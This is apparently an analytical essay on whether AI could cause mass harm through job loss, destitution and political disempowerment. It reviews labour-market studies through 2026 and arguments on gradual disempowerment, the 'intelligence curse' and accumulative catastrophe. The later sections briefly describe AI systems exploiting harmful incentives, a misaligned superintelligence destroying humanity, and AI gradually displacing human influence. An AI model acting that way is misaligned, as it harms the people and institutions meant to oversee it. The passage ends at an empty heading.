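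In all three accounts, output can rise sharply while workers receive a shrinking share of it. The accounts differ on how low wages go, mainly because they assume that different inputs are scarce. None requires AI to be smarter than people, only able to do their work. However, Barnett's longer forecast runs well past the time when many researchers expect superintelligence.

### From wages to household income

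Suppose AI doubles an economy's output while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
| Labour income | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |

If society becomes twice as rich while workers as a group earn a third less, what happens to a household depends on what it owns. If all wages fall by a third and all capital income quadruples, a household that began with 90% of its income from wages and 10% from capital breaks even. A household that loses all its wages breaks even only if it began with at least a quarter of its income from capital. These figures are optimistic, because a savings account is unlikely to grow as fast as shares in an AI company.

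A fairly small tax on capital income could cover the loss. Restoring workers' income to 60 would take 20 of the 160 that goes to capital, or one-eighth. Letting their income double along with output would take half. Either tax would depend on people whose labour nobody needs still being able to get governments to collect it.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect the loss of work to AI to go well. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer, but the evidence they offer is real. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35%. They also cite Qatar, where citizens make up only 6% of the workforce and live very well on an economy that migrants keep running. They suggest that humanity would be in the position of the citizens, and AI in that of the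 migrants.

The comparison also shows that the harm depends heavily on who qualifies for welfare. Qatar's migrants are ineligible for most of its benefits. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve", but call the risk small for citizens of high-income democracies. Most of the world's people live outside those countries. If AI replaced call-centre workers in a poor country and the profits went to companies abroad, the country's government would lose a source of tax revenue just when it needed more. Destitution affecting millions of people seems most plausible in such countries.

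The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, doubts that the chain will get this far. He expects declining pay and unpleasant job changes for many workers, staggered over years and probably decades, but not unemployment that is both as bad as in 2009–13 and longer-lasting. He objects that predictions of rapid growth combined with mass unemployment don't explain what all the extra output would be for. Korinek and Suh's model does offer an answer, since their parameters imply that 56% of output goes into building more capital after a collapse. But in that model, a single representative household owns everything and is happy to save. It is much less clear whether real owners would invest so much when so many customers were short of money.

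### From lost jobs to deaths

Job loss can shorten lives even in a rich country. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the work records of men in Pennsylvania to national death records. They studied men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, and compared those who then left firms that shrank by at least 30% in the early and mid-1980s with similar men who had not lost their jobs this way. In the year after the men lost their jobs, their death rates were 50 to 100% higher than expected, and twenty years later they were still 10 to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years sooner.

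Firms might have dismissed their least healthy workers, which would produce the same pattern, so Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with workers at stable firms. The results were consistent. Lower pay may account for half to three-quarters of the long-run effect. Displaced workers earned about 40% less than expected in the first year after displacement and still about 15% less after eleven years.

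These rates give a rough idea of what AI displacement might do. Suppose 10 million people lose their jobs, somewhat more than the roughly 8 million Americans who lost theirs in the Great Recession, according to the economist Ann Huff Stevens. At a normal death rate of 0.4% a year, 40,000 of them would die in the first year anyway. A rise of 50 to 100% would add 20,000 to 40,000 deaths.

That toll would be terrible, but far below millions. At the same rates, AI would have to displace 250 to 500 million people to cause one million extra deaths in a year. If displacement causes mass harm, it will therefore probably do so mostly through destitution.

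The estimate may not apply well to job losses caused by AI. Sullivan and von Wachter studied long-serving men, many of them in heavy industry, during a severe regional recession, and they had too few women to analyse. American workers often lose health insurance along with a job. In Europe, one study found extra deaths in Sweden for up to four years, and another found none in Finland. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement suffered little effect. Overall death rates tend to fall in recessions, perhaps because people who keep their long-term prospects gain some free time.

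Job losses from AI could also do more harm than those in Pennsylvania. Most of the men who lost jobs there eventually found steady work at lower pay. If AI were replacing people across many occupations at once, the next job might be much harder to find. Generous benefits would reduce the harm, especially if lost income is the main cause of the deaths.

### How long could it last?

Britain's industrial revolution is the usual example of how long workers can wait to benefit from new machines. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, with no wage growth from 1800 to 1830. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. In Allen's explanation, which resembles the race in Korinek and Suh's model, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits surged, and factory owners gradually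 invested those profits until the supply of capital caught up with demand. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of this. Using newer data, he finds that by 1820 output per worker was only 15.9% higher than in 1770 and real earnings 11.6% higher, so there was little growth for anyone to capture. The gap between output and earnings widened after 1820 but had mostly closed by 1850. He also finds that labour's share of income did not fall in the first half of the 19th century. Workers' living costs rose relative to the prices of what they made, notably cotton cloth, so their pay bought less even though employers were not keeping a larger share. Rapid population growth also held wages back. Crafts concludes that economists should look elsewhere for a precedent for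 AI sharply reducing labour's share, and he seems to be right about the national average.

The handloom weavers are a better precedent. When machines took over spinning, yarn became cheap and the weavers gained, according to the MIT Stone Center (2026). Weaving was in effect the bottleneck. Then factories adopted the power loom, and the weavers' wages and working conditions deteriorated. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, report that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo had thought machinery would help workers, but he changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles. The power loom had no intelligence, so a technology does not need to be superintelligent to make one group of workers suffer for a generation.

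People usually reply, correctly, that new work eventually appeared after earlier automation and later generations were far better off. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this was not automatic. In their view, automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for people or enough extra hiring in related industries, and workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains.

Human-level AI could weaken the reply further. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI model, for instance, involves defining a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. An AI that can already do those things can do the new job as soon as the job exists. New work for people would then have to be work that AI can't do from a computer, such as physical care and repairs, or work that people prefer other people to do. There may be plenty of it, but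 a displaced accountant would need time to retrain and might earn less. If the adjustment lasted as long as the 30 years of flat wages that Allen describes, superintelligence could well arrive before the adjustment ended.

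## What has AI done to jobs so far?

By late 2026, AI had not caused widespread job losses in the United States, where most of the detailed research comes from. But young people found it harder to get hired in occupations where AI can do some of the work, and AI is probably one reason. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown AI caused, because generative AI arrived at about the same time as higher interest rates, widespread remote work and the end of a hiring boom.

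### How researchers look for AI's effect

Employers rarely record that they left a job unfilled because of AI, so economists compare groups of workers. They first give each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could do. One common set of scores uses GPT-4's ratings of how easily language models could automate each task in an occupation. Another, by the economist Michael Webb, measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with abilities described in AI patents. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts the tasks people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. An occupation can rank high on one measure and lower on another, and a high score for potential automation does not mean that employers are using AI.

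Researchers then compare exposed and less exposed workers before and after a chosen date, usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

estimated effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally, but not of other things that hit the exposed group harder. Several things besides AI may have done so. Interest rates began rising in March 2022. Technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made firms warier of beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. And when hiring slows, people looking for their first job tend to suffer most.

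### The gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports the best-known finding, based on records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Much of the research since has tested whether AI was responsible.

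In an August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms through June 2026. Their main measure no longer adjusted for individual firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. On the same measure, this gap was 15% in July 2025.

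Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% in the whole sample, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

Some details suggest that AI is a cause. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where people used it to assist their work. The decline was also sharpest in the states with the highest Claude use. To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, while allowing for other differences.

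| Allowing for | Change in young workers' employment, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this measure, but education explains about half. AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the larger estimate, made without that adjustment, wrongly attributes some of the pandemic's effect to AI. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least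 exposed fifth.

Timing is a more serious problem. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They argue that the later fall in employment was the delayed result of a hiring freeze that had already begun. Such a freeze would reduce employment among young workers first, because workers leave the 22-to-25 age group within four years and only new hires can replace them. The Harvard economist David Deming makes a similar point about timing in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), and suspects remote work as a cause.

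Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the decline began early. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on other occupations during the pandemic and had lost that gain by November 2022. They then fell about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position and were still falling in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The end of the pandemic boom would explain the loss of the first 13 points much better than the further fall of 17. The early hiring freeze is good evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about why it continued for more than three years.

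The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's data. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, but different ones for education, health and public administration. A change in the survey's weighting may explain part of the difference. Young people whom ADP's mostly larger firms no longer hire may also be finding similar work at firms outside the sample, which would make the harm considerably smaller than the 19% figure implies.

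### Longer searches for work

Unemployment depends on how quickly people lose jobs and how quickly they find them. If *s* is the share of workers who lose or leave a job each month, *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one, and nobody enters or leaves the workforce, unemployment settles at

*s* / (*s* + *f*)

With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, the unemployment rate is 3.8%. If *f* drops to 20%, the unemployment rate rises to 4.8%, even though no more people are losing their jobs than before.

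In November, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis for the Cleveland Fed, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs any faster than before.

The Richmond Fed paper *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found a similar slowdown among people who normally have little trouble finding work. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for workers who are almost always employed, but by only 2 points for those who are unemployed more often. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 and 10 points, respectively. The recent decline was largest in occupations that score high on Webb's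 patent measure.

But these workers are a small share of the unemployed. In a companion brief, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), the same economists calculated that steadily employed workers in exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the national slowdown in leaving unemployment since mid-2023, while less exposed workers account for roughly half. That third is best read as an upper limit on how much AI contributed to the slowdown through its effect on the exposed group, because the calculation does not separate AI from other pressures on those occupations, such as remote work.

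Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied a group whose jobs many people expected AI to affect first. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to measure unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer with earlier summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. None of the comparisons showed a significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment. When they looked at occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work.

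This result conflicts less with the Cleveland Fed's than it seems to, because most young graduates don't work in shrinking occupations. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that 85% of them are in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. If unemployment rose by four percentage points among the other 15%, the rate for all young graduates would rise by only 0.6 points, which a survey could easily miss. The result still counts against any claim that AI has already shut graduates in general out of work.

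EPI adds that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that few graduates do, employment of workers up to age 30 fell in occupations exposed to AI relative to other occupations. Young people without degrees may therefore be a poor comparison group, since AI could be harming some of them too.

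Other researchers think AI has played a smaller part or none. According to The Daily Upside, the New York Fed attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Their unemployment rate rose from an average of 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic to 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points. Those figures end before 2026, and Fairlie and Wu think that may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for the effect to show. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) found that a general fall in job openings did the most to weaken young people's prospects between April 2023 and December 2025, while demand for AI-related jobs played a smaller but meaningful part.

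An analysis published by Yale Budget Lab on 14 October found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with AI's arrival either. Both findings are consistent with a real but narrow effect on young people in certain jobs. A review for Brookings goes further, calling claims of harm to particular groups premature. Nobody has proved that AI caused the harm, but some effect is more likely than not, because slower hiring in occupations exposed to AI now appears in both payroll records and unemployment data, and the gap in the payroll records has kept widening.

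### Displacement without layoffs

An employer can replace people with AI without dismissing anyone. Suppose an insurance company with ten thousand claims handlers loses 15% of them each year to retirement and other jobs. If it lets AI take over their work instead of hiring replacements, it will have about 5,200 handlers after four years. Nearly half the jobs will be gone, but layoff statistics won't show it. The people harmed are those the company would have hired, and most of them will never know they lost that chance.

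The payroll data fit this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations were leaving or losing jobs less often than before. The gap with other young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. As a partial exception, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, whose *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) follows unemployment insurance claims, found suggestive evidence in related research of more layoffs among exposed California workers with degrees.

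Unemployment figures can miss these people too. The Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them went straight from outside the workforce into a job. A student who has a job offer before graduation is never counted as unemployed, and neither is one who gets no offer and enrols in a master's degree instead. This may be why the Richmond Fed found only a modest fall in the job-finding rate of new entrants. Its exposure groups are also based on a worker's current or most recent occupation, which someone who has never had a job lacks.

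Fairlie and Wu tested part of this idea by also counting as unemployed those graduates who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. This raised the graduate unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the wider rate still showed no significant increase in summer 2026. A large hidden group of graduates who have given up looking therefore seems unlikely. The wider rate still leaves out graduates who returned to study or took jobs that don't need a degree.

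Nationally, hiring is slow and layoffs are rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Labor Department figures showing that employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, about 1% of all employees. In early November, new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest on record. Those claims alone show no sign that AI has harmed workers.

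Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs* for Axios, report an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (about 31.9 million rather than 33.4 million). The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. It assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at that pace, and the researchers say that interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of the gap. The actual fall in white-collar employment is smaller but easier to verify. It has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

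### Pay

Evidence on pay is more contradictory. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The wage effect was strongest among low-paid workers and insignificant among top earners.

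Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell while base pay changed little. The Dallas Fed also found that pay in exposed sectors was not falling. Average weekly pay in the most exposed industries had risen by 8.5% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, according to The Dallas Express.

Averages like these can mislead, because if a firm stops hiring juniors, its average pay goes up even when nobody gets a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking separately at new hires and at people who stayed with the same firm. Among those who stayed, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Edlich and Slok's result for low earners may have another cause, such as the end of the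 post-pandemic labour shortages that had raised low pay. So far there is no convincing sign of a general fall in wages.

### Forecasts and company statements

In the 2027 outlook that Lichtenberg describes, Goldman Sachs economists expect about one more year of slow hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement has a larger effect. They noted that 2026 had begun with fears of an AI layoff wave, but layoffs had stayed historically low. In October, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI. Nine percent would be roughly 14 million people, based on the approximately 159 million employees implied by September's hiring figures.

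Goldman reasons that firms automate mostly in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. A recession may force managers to make layoffs they were reluctant to make before. This is plausible, but it makes the timing hard to predict, and Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027. The next recession should be a much better test of AI's effect on layoffs than the past four years.

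Sceptics think the delay may be permanent for many jobs. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to do more checking and supervision as AI takes over the core of the work. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, including companionship, loyalty and having someone to share the blame. Those reasons would probably protect current employees better than job seekers.

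Company leaders' statements are weaker evidence, since many of these leaders sell AI or invest in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His prediction runs until 2030, so it could still come true, but the labour market has barely moved in that direction. Fairlie and Wu also quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that firms use AI as an excuse for cuts and that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. If he is right about the date, AI can't explain much of the decline before 2026, and studies that stop in 2025 are poor evidence about what happens next.

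### How far this is from mass harm

Evidence of mass harm would have to show that millions of people had lost work or never found it because of AI, that they still lacked comparable pay a year or more later, and that their households could no longer afford food or housing even with savings and benefits. A rise in deaths among working-age people would be another sign. The best evidence would come from following the same people for years through tax, benefit and death records, as Sullivan and von Wachter did in Pennsylvania, and checking whether those from occupations exposed to AI fared worse.

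AI's effects on jobs so far are far below the level of mass harm. Even if AI had caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, and each missing job had left one person destitute, 1.5 million workers would be destitute, not counting their dependants. The real number must be far smaller, because other causes explain some of the shortfall and many of the people affected have found different work. Long-term unemployment does not suggest a hidden crisis either. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that the rate had been stable since August 2025, although people out of work for six months or longer made up a larger share of the unemployed in most groups than before the pandemic.

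Goldman's upper estimate would be much closer. If 14 million people lost their jobs at once and died at the rates seen in Pennsylvania, there would be roughly 28,000 to 56,000 extra deaths in the first year. Millions could become destitute if about one in seven ended up with neither work nor adequate support. However, Goldman expects the losses to be spread over the transition, which would give many workers time to find other jobs.

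These measurements also come almost entirely from the United States, so they would miss destitution in poorer countries. A fall in call-centre hiring in Manila would not appear in ADP's payroll data, even if an American company's use of AI had caused it.

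## Would people who lose economic value also lose political power?

A tax on capital income could make up for workers' lost wages, but only if governments kept collecting it for people whose work they no longer needed. Some researchers expect that governments would gradually lose interest in this, because governments look after citizens partly in return for labour, taxes and cooperation. Citizens would probably lose some influence this way, but there is much less reason to think they would lose their political freedom, at least in established democracies and while soldiers, police officers and electricians are still human.

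### Why institutions serve people

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned with their interests in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also can't run without human work and thought.
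3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive.

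Most of the argument rests on the second claim. A government that depends on income tax benefits from educated, productive citizens, and one that depends on an army has to limit how badly it treats the population its soldiers come from. Officials can apply a harsh rule leniently, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens. They add that South Korea and Taiwan needed to educate their people while they were autocracies, and that this helped both countries become democracies about two generations later.

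People could lose influence this way even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked, because every company and ministry could have a good reason to employ fewer people. A deliberate seizure of power is a separate danger.

Retired people are some evidence against the second claim. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions, which suggests that votes protect people even when their labour is no longer needed. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the government still needs those workers. No democracy has yet had an electorate made up mostly of people whose work it didn't need.

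### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or benefits, while most economic activity serves AI operations | AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
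| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI makes most of what people read and watch | Harmful ideologies can spread between AI systems even if they destroy their human followers |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out most policy | Governments treat citizens as a nuisance, under laws nobody can understand |

Relative economic disempowerment is not mass harm as defined here, because it need not leave anyone destitute. Relative political disempowerment is harder to classify. Elected politicians already depend on advice they only partly understand from officials and lobbyists, and few people would call that a loss of political freedom. A reasonable test is whether voters can still remove a government and reverse what it did.

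Feedback between the economy, culture and government could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and replace more workers. The tobacco industry used lobbying and advertising to influence laws and public attitudes for decades.

If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it no longer needs its citizens for revenue, while they come to depend on it for food and rent. Such a tax would protect households from destitution but make them easier to coerce. This is probably the paper's most important point, since redistribution is the remedy most people propose.

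How far such feedback would go depends on its strength. Suppose every loss of influence causes a further loss *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the losses add up to

total loss = first loss / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the total loss is twice the first loss, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times the first loss. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses never shrink, so the total keeps growing. Influence can't really be measured on a single scale, but the formula shows why the effect of a vicious circle depends on its strength. Kulveit and colleagues describe many vicious circles but don't estimate how strong any of them is.

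### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' labour. A rentier state relies largely on income from a natural resource, usually oil, and such states often do less for ordinary people than their wealth would allow, a pattern known as the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that AI will have a similar effect. They think AI resembles oil more than the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to produce, a few companies and states will control it, and those who profit from it will not need anyone else's work. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and a petrostate still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

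Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the earlier example of an economy that doubles its output, capital's share of income rose to 80%. A government that taxed wages and capital income at the same rate would then get 80% of that revenue from capital, slightly more than the share Saudi Arabia gets from oil. But capital income can belong to millions of shareholders who also vote, so the comparison works best if ownership of AI is highly concentrated.

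Norway is the standard counterexample. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, about the same share as Norway gets from oil, but in 2024 about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Dependence on a resource can't explain the difference. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

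The objection is fair, and comparing more countries gives better evidence. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic countries did not. The economic version of the resource curse is not automatic either. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, the economist Frankel (2026) argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that growing oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. His argument does not address how resource wealth affects political rights.

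Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison than Norway and Congo. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had one autocrat for decades, and both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still provide food and medical care if it fears they will revolt. But Omanis got hospitals without getting political freedom, and citizens of a country with advanced AI could likewise avoid destitution while losing political power.

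Norway is also a limited test, because about 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil and the country has always needed its workers. It shows that a strong democracy can survive a huge windfall, but not that one could survive most of its citizens becoming economically unnecessary. Qatar, where migrants do most of the work, is a closer comparison, but it is a monarchy whose citizens had little political power to lose.

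### How smaller harms could combine

Disempowerment is one of several harms that might build up together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence, that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

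Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets, already unstable because of AI trading, collapse, and people who no longer trust any news source riot instead of cooperating. Governments busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

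Kasirzadeh argues that the harms in the scenario aren't independent, which makes it more likely that they all happen. If five harms each had an independent 20% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 1 in 3,000. If the first had a 20% chance and each later one had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, it would be about 1 in 39. These numbers are invented, as the scenario gives none. The scenario makes a plausible case that specialists who study surveillance, unemployment and cyberattacks separately could underestimate the total danger, but it can't show that the danger is large.

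Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 is a mixed example, because the same connections helped companies develop and distribute vaccines within about a year. But a collapse needn't be permanent to cause mass harm, since a blackout across three continents could kill millions even if every country eventually rebuilt.

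### Would people resist?

People would presumably object to all this long before 2040. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Their scenarios omit negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. For example, English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may be better placed to organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

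In the formula above, resistance reduces *r*. Lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 would cut the total loss by four-fifths, so leaving resistance out could greatly exaggerate the danger. But the charge that these arguments leave it out is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society's ability to correct itself weakens as harms accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies and states would have growing means to prevent it. They all disagree about how strong resistance would be, and the machine-breakers are not an encouraging precedent, since Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

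The American backlash against data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, is a more recent test. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth nearly $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*. In July, New York became the first state to pause construction of very large data centres, for a year. In the November midterm elections, voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count reported in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same result. Bloomberg Economics, apparently using a wider list, counted 46 measures that had passed or were on course to pass, at least 17 of them outright bans on large data centres, according to *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*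 (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

Voters also elected people with more power than a town council. The new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on halting data centre construction until the state legislates on its effects. Texas accounts for 41% of the new US capacity expected in 2028, and *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of that year's national total could face delays. This is strong evidence against any scenario in which the public stays passive.

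But the votes may only delay construction. Most of the data centres due in 2027 are already being built, so the votes will barely reduce the number of AI agents that companies can run by then. Few analysts expect Democrats to block construction permanently, according to Curi. Before the election, The Week's *The data center backlash* described a general halt as unlikely because too many officials wanted a share of the investment, with six technology companies expected to spend about $1 trillion on data centres in 2027. Companies refused permission in Ohio can also try another state or country.

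Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI's expansion. A company could address the first by paying for its own power stations and still replace as many office workers as before. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a convenient proxy for larger debates about the future, so some of the anger may outlast cheaper electricity. However, on the same day as the data centre votes, a Californian proposal for a 5% tax on fortunes above $1 billion appeared to be heading for defeat after technology leaders funded the campaign against it. For displaced workers, the tax's likely defeat outweighs the encouragement of the data centre votes, because a tax of that kind is closer to what they would need.

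The industry has also responded as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that AI's backers are spending more on politics because they fear the local movement could spread to national policy. Resistance and the reaction to it are both growing, and one election isn't enough to tell which will prove stronger.

### Resistance without labour

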